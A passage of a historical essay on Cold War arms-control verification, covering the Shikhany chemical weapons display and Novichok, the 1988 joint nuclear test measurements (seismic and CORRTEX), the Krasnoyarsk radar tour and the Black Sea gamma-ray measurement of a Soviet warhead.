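In 1983 the Soviet Union declined an invitation to the American chemical weapons depot at Tooele, Utah, because it did not want to have to host a visit in return. After Shikhany that reason no longer applied. In November 1987, six Soviet experts under Yuri Nazarkin, their chief negotiator in Geneva, spent two days at Tooele, where the US Army stored and destroyed chemical weapons.

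After the visit, the two sides still disagreed about how soon a treaty was possible. Press' *Arms experts at odds over pact* (1987) reports that Nazarkin thought one possible by the following May, while Friedersdorf called such hopes "overly optimistic". Friedersdorf said the United States wanted a treaty so tight that the Soviets could not cheat. Each side also found the other's disclosures incomplete. Friedersdorf said the United States still lacked details of what was in the Soviet arsenal and where, and Razuvanov complained that the Americans had told their guests nothing about chemical weapons for the US Navy.

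Soviet representatives also visited Munster in West Germany that autumn, and in 1988 a team of 13 went to Porton Down, Britain's chemical defense laboratory. Britain had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1956, so it had no arsenal to show. According to *Russian and British teams discuss chemical warfare* (Chemistry in Britain, 1988), the hosts showed facilities for destroying agents safely, and soldiers demonstrated protection and decontamination for 45 minutes. A British team was due to visit Shikhany afterwards.

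### From the display to the convention

The British government had called the October display "a welcome, albeit limited, step". In a parliamentary answer in Hansard, it asked for much more openness about stockpiles and factories and noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had discussed exchanging data. The two countries agreed to do so in September 1989, when Shevardnadze and the American secretary of state, James Baker, signed a memorandum in Wyoming. Under it, they would first exchange general figures and visits, then exchange detailed figures and allow inspections to check them. Both governments would thus have to state the quantities they held, which the Soviet Union had not done at Shikhany.

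In June 1990 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut each country's stock to 5,000 tons, but it never entered into force. Negotiators in Geneva finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and governments began signing it in Paris on January 13, 1993. The convention bans chemical weapons altogether, requires their destruction and provides for inspections, including challenge inspections of suspect sites.

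The display contributed only a little to this, because the main Soviet concessions came first. The Federation of American Scientists lists them by date. The Soviet Union accepted continuous inspection of weapons destruction in February 1984, inspection of the elimination of weapons factories in January 1986 and inspection of the chemical industry that November. In February 1987 it agreed to declare all its stocks and their locations at the start of a treaty. In August, two months before the visit, it accepted short-notice inspections without a right of refusal. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a United Nations study, likewise attributes the progress of 1987 to the new Soviet position on verification.

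The talks did not speed up after the visit either. By the end of 1988 some delegations felt the talks had slowed, and Bernauer found no significant progress in 1989 on the main political disputes. Pakistan's ambassador, Kamal (1989), was more positive about the work on details, which he described in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* as moving at "an impressive pace". But even on his account the treaty was years later than Nazarkin had hoped.

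Events outside the talks probably mattered more. Iraq's use of poison gas against Iran showed that chemical weapons could spread and that armies would use them. CBW Events' *September 2018 selections* (2018) records that this led President Reagan to call in September 1988 for an international conference to reaffirm the existing ban on their use. The treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles gave both superpowers another reason to act, because chemical warheads might have replaced the missiles they were giving up. The Trench (2018) credits the 1991 Gulf War with pushing the Geneva negotiations to their conclusion. It also suggests that better relations between Washington and Moscow made the global ban seem less urgent, because the two governments were less afraid of each other's chemical weapons.

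The display made the earlier concessions more believable. A promise to admit inspectors under a future treaty requires no action until the treaty exists, but for the display the Soviet army had to let foreigners with cameras into a closed base. Almost nothing about the makeup of the Soviet stockpile had been public before the visit, but a good deal was public afterwards. SIPRI considered the political effect more important than the technical data and believed the visit had improved the climate of the talks. It did not measure this effect, which is hard to separate from the effect of the missile treaty.

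### The missing nerve agents

The visitors were right to suspect that they had not seen the newest Soviet weapons. In May 1971 the Soviet leadership had approved a secret program, Foliant, to create a new generation of chemical weapons, according to CISSM's *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (2019). Fedorov writes that the program developed its nerve agents in 1973–1976 and yielded five promising ones. They became known as Novichok, Russian for "newcomer". One of them, A-232, was also suitable for a binary weapon.

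Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist whose job was to keep Foliant's chemicals from leaking into the air and water, helped disclose the program in 1992. Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'* draws on his memoirs, in which he wrote that the military had been developing binary bombs since the 1970s and had tested them at Shikhany itself. He described his work as part of "a conspiracy against the future convention on chemical weapons". In October 1987, the official route had taken the visitors through the base's laboratory zone, with commentary from staff, to an exhibition area that seemed to have been built for the occasion.

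Fedorov never worked on chemical weapons and relied on others for what he knew of Foliant, but other insiders also came forward. *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (Waller, 2016) reports that Vladimir Uglev, a weapons designer and local councillor in Shikhany, described fifteen years of work on hundreds of deadly compounds. Andrei Zheleznyakov, another scientist, told a Russian newspaper about a laboratory accident that exposed him to a Novichok agent in 1987, the year of the display. A press report preserved by News Sniffer says that the poison eventually killed him. Russian officials said in 2018 that Novichok did not exist. That is hard to reconcile with the decision, described by Proekt, to try Mirzayanov in 1993 for revealing state secrets about it.

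The hosts almost certainly knew about Foliant. Fedorov lists a State Prize for Pikalov in 1981 for the program and a Lenin Prize for Kuntsevich in 1991 for binary weapons. The working paper may still have been literally accurate on this point, because it referred to "standard" munitions and to binary weapons "in the Soviet Army". The new weapons had probably not entered service, since testing continued until 1991 or 1992. Pikalov's statement that no other types existed in the Soviet Union was unqualified, and it was false if the new munitions were already being tested.

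The work also continued as the treaty drew closer. On October 6, 1989, less than two weeks after the Wyoming memorandum, the Soviet leadership issued a decree on developing binary weapons. In 1992, scientists in Moscow told the Baltimore Sun that research on new nerve gases was continuing even as Russia joined other countries in presenting the finished convention to the United Nations (report reproduced in Lowry, 2018).

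The omission may have affected the convention too. The convention bans any poison intended for war, but routine declarations and inspections depend on lists of named chemicals. In 1989 the negotiators discussed an extra list for highly toxic chemicals that could be used as weapons but, as far as they knew, were not. The Novichok agents would have been obvious candidates. The negotiators could not agree on the extra list, and the convention's members added Novichok agents to the existing lists only in 2019, the year after someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal with one in England. If the Soviet Union had shown the agents in 1987, the negotiators would have had good reason to list them from the start.

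The Shikhany display proved that the 19 munitions existed. It provided almost no evidence for the Soviet claim that there were no others, because a government hiding Novichok would have shown the same munitions as a government with nothing newer. Showing more old shells would not have helped.

The visitors would have had better evidence if they could have chosen which places to see, but they would still have needed to know where to look. The agents existed in small experimental batches, which are much easier to hide than a stockpile of 40,000 tons. Scientists from the program revealed the agents five years after the visit, at the risk of prison.

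## The joint nuclear tests of 1988

The diplomats at Shikhany had to take their hosts' word for most of what they learned. At the Nevada explosion ten months later, Soviet scientists used their own instruments, and in September 1988 Americans did the same at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The two governments called the two tests the Joint Verification Experiment. They hoped it would settle a dispute over a treaty they had signed fourteen years earlier but had not ratified.

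### The disputed limit

President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on July 3, 1974. It limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), Washington most likely chose that figure because it would barely affect American weapons development. The director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon first proposed 100, but the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150. The limit did not take effect until 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test larger warheads. A companion treaty signed in 1976 set the same limit for individual explosions for industrial purposes, such as excavation.

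President Carter withdrew both treaties from the Senate because he wanted to ban nuclear tests altogether. The Reagan administration opposed any further limits on testing and said it could not reliably verify compliance with this one. Both governments claimed to observe the limit anyway, but during the 1980s American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and the Soviet Union made accusations of its own.

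The American charge rested on seismometers outside the Soviet Union. An underground explosion shakes the earth as an earthquake does, and seismologists calculate its magnitude, a logarithmic measure, from the size of the waves that reach distant stations. They then work out the yield, the energy released, from the formula

*M* = *A* + *B* log *Y* + bias correction.

Here *M* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants that seismologists derive from past explosions of known yield. The American government kept its constants secret, but it had based them on tests in Nevada and on French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves, whereas the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lies on old, cold rock that transmits them well. The same bomb therefore produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan, and the bias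 correction is supposed to allow for this.

A small error in the correction has a large effect because the scale is logarithmic. Suppose that *B* is 0.75 and the true difference between the sites is 0.35 units of magnitude. An analyst who ignores the difference will overestimate log *Y* by 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.47, and so overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^0.47, or about 2.9. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440. If the analyst applied only half the correction, the same test would look like 257 kilotons, and any test above 88 kilotons would appear to break the treaty.

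American officials had known about this problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. After 1976, the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit, and in 1977 its scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting. But the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be sure not to underestimate a Soviet test. The government later increased the correction several times.

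Even with the right correction, individual measurements vary. Officials rated the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. This was possible, but van der Vink and Paine put the chance that a 300-kiloton explosion would register as 150 or less at under one in forty. A 200-kiloton test could just as easily be overestimated at 250 kilotons, and each further illegal test would add to the risk of exposure.

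Congress's technical advisers doubted the charge of cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might appear to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests over it. This would be expected if both countries tested up to the limit and obeyed it, since about half of the measurements of a test at the limit will come out too high. Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons, also found the Soviet record consistent with the limit. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (January 1987), the seismologist Lynn Sykes argued that Americans had generally overestimated Soviet yields.

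The administration's defenders could accept all this and still object to the treaty. *Test ban compliance*, an article in Science, stated their case that remote seismic estimates were too inaccurate for effective verification, even if the record looked lawful. The disagreement was about how much accuracy the United States needed. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty because they thought the Soviet Union would gain little from an occasional illegal test that escaped notice. Reagan's Defense Department replied that most Soviet long-range missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, so an illegal test of 300 to 450 kilotons would be militarily useful.

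### How CORRTEX works

President Reagan wanted to renegotiate the treaty around an American technique called CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. It measures the shock wave close to the bomb.

1. Engineers drill a second hole about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb, and lower an electrical cable to a point deeper than the bomb.
2. A recorder on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their return, which gives the cable's length.
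3. The bomb explodes, and its electromagnetic pulse tells the recorder when to start the clock. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it at ever shallower points, so the working length shrinks within thousandths of a second.
4. Analysts convert each length into the distance between the shock wave and the center of the explosion.
5. They compare the growth of that radius with a formula from earlier tests. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outward faster.

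The Office of Technology Assessment gives the formula as

*R* = 6.29 *W*^(1/3) (*t* / *W*^(1/3))^0.475,

where *R* is the radius in meters, *t* is the time in milliseconds and *W* is the yield in kilotons. After two milliseconds, the shock wave from a 150-kiloton bomb should be 21.0 meters from the center, and that from a 100-kiloton bomb 19.6 meters. Because the two distances are so close, an error of one percent in the radius causes an error of almost six percent in the yield. If surveyors misjudge the distance between the cable and the bomb by a meter, the estimate will be wrong by about 50 kilotons near the treaty limit.

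Analysts also need to know the type of rock. The formula works best during a short interval, from about 0.5 to 2.6 milliseconds for a 150-kiloton bomb, when the type of rock makes the least difference. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, analysts who used 4.5 milliseconds of data got estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons, with an average of 110. When they used a narrower interval, chosen from experience, the average was 60. The administration called CORRTEX a direct measurement, but van der Vink and Paine object that analysts using it infer the yield from the movement of the surrounding rock, as they do with a seismometer.

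The administration claimed that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar types of rock. It compared this with a factor of two for seismic methods, but that figure was out of date. Seismologists could reduce the uncertainty by combining estimates from several kinds of wave. If *Z* methods have independent errors, each with an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is *K*^(1/√*Z*), so three methods with a factor of two each would together give about 1.5. Combining methods does not remove the error from geology. To remove that, scientists needed to calibrate their estimates by recording a few explosions at the site whose yields they knew by other means. The Office of Technology Assessment expected calibrated seismic estimates to match the accuracy of CORRTEX.

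| | Seismic, without calibration | Seismic, with calibration | CORRTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uncertainty near 150 kilotons** | Factor of 2 by the official rating, 1.5 to 1.6 with combined methods | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 1.3 |
| **Foreigners at the test site** | None | At most for the calibration explosions | For about ten weeks before every monitored test |
| **Use against secret tests** | Yes, down to low yields | Yes, and better with stations inside the country | None, because the host must prepare for the measurement |

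CORRTEX also risked revealing much more. The visitors could watch the hosts prepare a test and would have to examine the outside of the canister that held the bomb. Their cables would pick up the bomb's electromagnetic pulse, which could reveal details of its design. The Americans had built their recorders not to capture that information, and could insist on the same for Soviet equipment in Nevada. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Soviet Union had agreed in 1987 to reconsider its opposition to on-site measurements, but only if a demonstration proved that the method would not expose bomb secrets.

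The two methods could also be combined. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested using CORRTEX to establish the yields of a few calibration explosions, after which seismometers could handle routine monitoring without foreigners at the test site. A joint experiment could therefore persuade the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX at every large test, as the White House wanted, or provide the calibration that would make CORRTEX unnecessary afterwards.

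### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The administration complained that seismologists had no hard data from the Soviet Union, but by then a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), was collecting some. In May 1986 the NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and the two groups installed three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakhstan test site. They later organized the measurement of a Soviet warhead on a ship in the Black Sea.

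The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests from August 1985 to February 1987. The stations could still measure how well the local rock transmitted waves, because Soviet scientists set off chemical explosions of known size nearby. An instrument 255 kilometers away clearly recorded one of these, equal to ten tons of TNT. A second agreement, in June 1987, moved the three stations and provided for two more. In April 1988, verification researchers exploded ten tons of TNT beneath the Black Rock Desert in Nevada, according to the Black Rock Desert Wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment*.

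This verification trial, run without the American government, could not settle whether earlier Soviet tests had been legal, but it showed that Moscow would let Americans run instruments near its most secret sites for months at a time. In July 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue the work with twelve stations. The Soviets seemed willing, but the White House rejected the idea. In June 1988 the administration told a congressional committee that such stations would serve "no practical purpose" for comparison with CORRTEX. It also complained that there was too little data to support the seismologists' claims.

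Something similar had happened in 1979, when the United States offered to set up a station in the Soviet city of Obninsk. The Soviets accepted within months, but Washington then withheld the equipment under export controls imposed after the invasion of Afghanistan.

### Nevada and Semipalatinsk

In 1987, specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva to help negotiate verification. They decided to compare the measuring methods at real explosions, one in each country. Site visits began in January 1988, and a photograph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* shows the Soviet flag over the Nevada Test Site that month. Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the detailed agreement in Moscow on May 30, as Reagan and Gorbachev watched.

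Seven Soviet scientists were already living at the Nevada site in May 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Detonated at Nevada Site*. By July, six of them had been there during three ordinary American weapons tests, and 34 American technicians were working in Semipalatinsk (Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*). The US Air Force flew in 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows Air Force crews loading it. When a huge American transport plane landed, a local resident reportedly asked whether this was war.

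Troy Wade, who took part in the negotiations on the American side, recalled in the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) that the Soviet guests also caused tension among workers in Nevada, and that both delegations included intelligence agents. These teams lived at the rival's test site for months, while the guests at Bikini in 1946 had spent a few weeks on a ship. Both governments must have expected the visitors to learn more than the yield of one bomb.

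The American bomb, called Kearsarge, exploded on August 17. Discover's *Testing nuclear weapons is more important than ever* describes Siegfried Hecker, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, sitting in the control room thirty miles away with seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists. He was afraid the bomb would fizzle and make the American deterrent look unreliable. Opponents of a demonstration in 1945 had also worried about a dud, but in 1988 the witnesses came from the country the weapons were supposed to deter.

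The measurements were awkward for the American hosts. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX, the American method, had put the yield at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that the American method had registered an American "violation", while distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit. The State Department said the explosion conformed to the limit, and the chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said it was clearly below it.

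If the true yield was 140 kilotons, CORRTEX was wrong by no more than a factor of 1.16, well within its claimed accuracy. But the administration now wanted an allowance for measurement error that it had refused the Soviet Union for years. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, told a Russian newspaper in 2005 that the yield had been 180 kilotons, which is hard to reconcile with the TASS figure.

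The Soviet explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on September 14, with Americans measuring on site. Seismologists elsewhere could also estimate its yield, without a cable at the test site. Sykes and Ekström (1989), in *Comparison of seismic and hydrodynamic yield determinations*, combined two kinds of seismic wave with calibration curves from earlier work and estimated 113 kilotons, well under the limit.

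Although the explosions were public, the American government refused to release the measurements from the Soviet explosion, or the yields of five older Soviet tests that Moscow had supplied for calibration. Van der Vink and Paine write that the Soviet Union had permitted the release. Their evidence is a sworn statement by Thomas Cochran, an NRDC scientist, about what a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him. The Energy Department dismissed this as hearsay, and a former American ambassador to the talks declared that the two sides had never agreed on releasing the data. A lawsuit to obtain the data ended without success when the Soviet Union dissolved.

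Withholding these numbers prevented independent seismologists from testing their methods against the best available data, and it kept nothing secret from the rival, since both governments already had them. The seismologists had to rely on a list of older yields that Soviet scientists published in 1989. For four of those explosions, yields estimated from readings at a station in Norway agreed with the published ones to within a factor of 1.3. This supports the case for seismic methods, though four explosions are a small sample.

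### Ratification in 1990

Negotiators returned to Geneva and finished new verification protocols, which the two governments signed on June 1, 1990. These allowed the monitoring country to measure the shock wave with its own equipment, take rock samples and examine the container that held the bomb. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on September 25, and they entered into force on December 11.

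By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, on October 24. The United States had spent years persuading Moscow to accept CORRTEX, but never had the chance to use it to measure a Soviet explosion under the treaty.

### Whether the experiment was needed

The sequence of events fits the James Martin Center's view that the experiment made ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine accept that the experiment set useful precedents for inspection, but they regard the dispute it settled as largely spurious. In their view, officials who wanted to continue testing exaggerated the weakness of seismic methods and then offered CORRTEX as a remedy, though it could not help verify a complete ban. CORRTEX can measure only tests that the host has announced, and there would be none under a complete ban.

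Neither man was neutral. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, which administration witnesses called flawed, and Paine worked for the NRDC. But the administration supplied no technical evidence against the study when a congressional committee asked for it. Frank Gaffney, a senior Pentagon official, also described the strategy soon after he left office in 1988. He wrote that people in the government who hoped to slow the move towards a test ban regarded the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues", because the more time negotiators spent on techniques irrelevant to a ban, the easier it would be to resist one. White House officials privately told Scientific American much the same.

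This is good evidence of motive, but it does not show that the experiment delayed a full ban by much. The administration openly opposed a ban. In a statement on the day of the Nevada explosion, now in the Reagan Library, the White House said that the United States would have to continue testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. A government with that policy would have rejected a ban with or without CORRTEX. Van der Vink and Paine say that this unwillingness to stop testing was the main obstacle. The experiment probably relieved some of the pressure from Congress by making the administration look active.

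The 1974 treaty also had a gap. It required each side to disclose the yields of a few past tests for calibration but gave the other no way to check them, and many experts doubted figures that only the Soviet Union could vouch for. The joint explosion at Semipalatinsk gave Washington a Soviet yield that its own technicians had measured. One or two such explosions, together with seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, would probably have been enough to verify the 150-kiloton limit. The stations would also have helped to monitor a lower limit or a complete ban. The case for using CORRTEX at every large test was much weaker.

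Moscow's reasons for going along are less clear. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that once the testing moratorium had failed to win over Washington, negotiators were mainly anxious "not to offend" the Americans, from whom they wanted agreements on strategic weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. Van der Vink and Paine also speculate that Soviet weapons scientists welcomed CORRTEX because they too wanted to keep testing. If so, the scientists on both sides, who got on so well in 1988, shared an interest in the success of a method that allowed testing to continue.

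Both countries had claimed to observe the 150-kiloton limit since 1976, so the experiment did not make either of them test smaller bombs. Soviet testing stopped mostly because of domestic pressure. In February 1989 two underground tests leaked radioactive material, and a protest movement in Kazakhstan demanded that the site be closed. The last explosion there took place that October, and Kazakhstan shut the site permanently in 1991. In the United States, Congress imposed a moratorium in September 1992 against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush, who had wanted to continue with up to six tests a year.

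Many of the scientists considered meeting their counterparts more important than measuring the yield of the bombs. Mikhailov said he valued talking to American nuclear physicists more than the new monitoring procedures. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, remembered an American at Semipalatinsk who said he could no longer imagine how the two countries could start a war with each other. Participants tend to remember such occasions fondly, but these contacts lasted. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Hecker wrote in 2018 that American and Russian weapons scientists had gone on to work together for more than twenty years.

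## Soviet displays to American scientists and legislators, 1987 to 1989

In February 1987, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov proposed that the Soviet Union invite Americans to a secret laser test site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Pentagon had claimed that lasers there could attack satellites. Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to Gorbachev, wanted to disprove this. The Communist Party's Central Committee refused within a week because the visitors would quickly realize how old the equipment was, according to a staff report from the Kremlin's files used in *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010).

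Velikhov kept trying, and by July 1989 he had shown Americans a disputed radar, a nuclear warhead and the laser site. His guests were mostly members of Congress and scientists brought together by the NRDC, the environmental group behind the seismic stations in Kazakhstan. The U.S. government had not sent them, and they could not negotiate on its behalf. The hosts controlled who came in but kept little confidential, since they admitted journalists and let the visitors publish what they found.

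### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited missile defenses and allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 1,000 miles inside the Soviet Union and facing across Soviet territory. The Reagan administration called it a violation and feared it would direct interceptors against incoming warheads, a task known as battle management. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted.

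Officials on both sides knew more about the Krasnoyarsk radar than their governments said publicly. In a December 1986 note published by the National Security Archive, Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Central Committee, admitted that the radar's orientation contradicted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Six months earlier, according to Hoffman, the CIA had correctly concluded that the radar would close a gap in early warning and that the builders had chosen the site to save money and to be near transport. The CIA's report stayed secret until 2000.

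Three Democratic congressmen toured the Soviet radar site for about four hours in September 1987, with four congressional aides, the NRDC's Thomas Cochran and the seismologist Charles Archambeau. They saw several floors of the receiver building and two floors of the transmitter building. They took home samples of concrete, about 1,000 photographs and more than two hours of videotape, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). The construction was shoddy and at least two years from completion, and the walls were not reinforced against a nuclear blast.

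Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that the visitors also concluded from the spacing of the receiver's components that its wavelength was too long for battle management. But a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*, noted that the building had no antennas yet, so the visitors presumably measured the spacing between the places where the antennas would go.

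The delegation wrongly announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time" because it was not operating. The treaty explicitly covered radars under construction, as the commentary pointed out. A tour could not have cleared the Soviet Union, because the violation lay in the radar's location and direction, which satellites had already revealed. The visit could only provide evidence about the radar's purpose. Cochran later said, more accurately, that "Krasnoyarsk is not a threat, although it is a violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*).

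The State Department called the visit a small but welcome step and insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar. That October, Gorbachev offered to halt construction for a year. In November, five senior Soviet officials recommended bargaining for American concessions. As a last resort, they wrote in a memo held by the National Security Archive, Moscow could dismantle the equipment if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. Around the time of a treaty review in August 1988, a Soviet official privately conceded that the radar was in the wrong place, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. He suggested limiting the angle of its beam and letting Americans check. Washington instead declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" while the radar stood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

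The Soviet Union stopped building the radar in October 1988 and offered to turn the site into a space research center. In September 1989 Gorbachev promised President Bush that he would dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later, Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet legislature that the radar was an "open violation" of the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). He claimed that Gorbachev's government had needed four years to establish this, according to The Harvard Crimson (1989). Hoffman finds that dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 memo. Dismantling began in May 1990.

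American pressure explains this outcome better than the tour does. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Shevardnadze said removing the radar would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to a strategic arms agreement. Removing it would also strengthen Soviet complaints about American radars in Greenland and England. The tour may have made the retreat a little easier, because Moscow had less reason to protect an empty shell that foreigners had already photographed.

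### A warhead on the *Slava*

The next display was a verification trial. The Soviet Union wanted the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), then under negotiation, to limit long-range cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines. These missiles are small, and the nuclear and conventional versions often look identical. The United States was ahead in deploying them and argued that nobody could verify a limit. The two governments agreed at their December 1987 summit to experiment with ways to verify one, but then did nothing.

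Cochran and Velikhov arranged their own experiment. A joint group of American and Soviet scientists had calculated that detectors could pick up an unshielded warhead at tens of meters (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990, *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*), but the Soviet academician Valeri Barsukov had claimed a range of kilometers. The scientists needed a real warhead to settle such questions. According to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011), Gorbachev ordered the military to provide one despite strenuous objections from Yuli Khariton, who directed a Soviet weapons laboratory. Cochran heard this from his colleague Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, who said Khariton had told him.

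The American government opposed the experiment. The navy did not want to set a precedent for Soviet inspectors on American warships. It refused to confirm or deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons, partly because many foreign ports objected to them. Officials also feared that inspections might reveal warhead designs. They argued that the exercise would be pointless because a navy could shield its warheads or hide them below deck or on shore.

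On July 5, 1989, Cochran and four other American physicists boarded the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser anchored off Yalta. The four, who included Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland, came from American universities and laboratories. More than two dozen Soviet scientists took part, while three congressmen, the chief Soviet arms negotiator, a Soviet vice-admiral, reporters and KGB officers looked on. The Soviet navy had removed every cruise missile but one, which it said carried a nuclear warhead.

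The hosts told the Americans where to put their detector, and the team confirmed the spot by moving a small hand-held instrument along the launch tube. Cochran had learned the evening before that he could record for only ten minutes. A KGB officer stood over the team to enforce the limit, but Cochran and Fetter added "setup and calibration" periods and collected about 24 minutes of data.

### Reading the gamma rays

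Many radioactive atoms give off gamma rays when they decay, and each isotope emits them at its own fixed energies. The Americans used a cooled crystal of very pure germanium, about six centimeters across, to detect these rays. When the crystal absorbs a gamma ray, it produces an electrical pulse whose size is proportional to the ray's energy. An analyzer sorts the pulses by size into 4,096 narrow bands. The resulting graph, called a spectrum, has sharp peaks that identify the isotopes.

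In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) found peaks from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons. The clearest were at 186 thousand electron volts for the uranium and 414 for the plutonium. With the detector 73 centimeters from the center of the missile, they counted 393 gamma rays a second, compared with 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the deck 27 meters away.

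It would be simpler to ignore the peaks and look for a rise in the total count, but this works only at short range. The signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a detector at distance *r* counts *C* rays a second, of which *B* come from the background, the count will fall to a chosen alarm level *T* at a distance of

*r* √[(*C* − *B*) / (*T* − *B*)].

On the *Slava*, *r* was 0.73 meters, *C* was 393 and *B* was about 22. With a perfectly steady background, inspectors could set the alarm 4 percent above it and detect the warhead from 15 meters away. But the background varied by about a factor of two over 30 meters of the ship. If inspectors set the alarm at twice the background to avoid false alarms, the range would fall to 3 meters. They might also mistake depleted-uranium bullets for a warhead.

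The peaks are more reliable because common materials contain only minute amounts of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Fetter and his colleagues estimated that their detector could have identified both isotopes in ten minutes from 4 meters above the warhead. To the side, where the launch tube blocked more of the radiation, the range was 3 meters for plutonium and 1.5 meters for uranium.

### What the spectrum gave away

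A large piece of plutonium behind a thick layer of explosive can produce a peak of the same height as a smaller piece behind a thin layer, so many different designs fitted the data when Fetter and his colleagues tried to reconstruct the warhead. The plutonium could weigh from 3 to 6 kilograms, and the explosive could be 3 to 10 centimeters thick. They concluded that a short measurement from a few positions would not reveal sensitive design details.

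The warhead's gamma-ray spectrum contained a strong peak from thallium-208, which forms when uranium-232 decays. Reactors produce uranium-232, so Soviet factories must have made the warhead's uranium from used reactor fuel. Thallium-208 also emits unusually penetrating gamma rays, which would make such warheads easier to find.

Russian weapons laboratories later disputed the claim that the design was safe. According to Cochran, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory compared the spectrum with a library of American designs to find the best match. He heard that they had identified a two-stage weapon fueled with highly enriched uranium, which he thought did the Soviet Union no harm. But in 1989, in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*, he had suggested that discovering whether the weapon had two stages would take a series of readings a few centimeters apart. If the Livermore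 story is right, a measurement from a single position was enough for experts who already knew how to build warheads, and the five physicists had underestimated what a rival weapons laboratory could learn.

Fetter and his colleagues proposed a modified detector that could solve much of this problem. It would record only a few chosen energies, enough to confirm that uranium or plutonium was present, and discard the rest of the spectrum.

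### The Soviet helicopters

The Soviet teams brought instruments too, with mixed results. A truck-mounted gamma-ray telescope from Barsukov's institute failed to detect the warhead from the shore. Another large detector, on a vessel alongside the *Slava*, could not distinguish the warhead from the natural radioactivity of the ship's steel.

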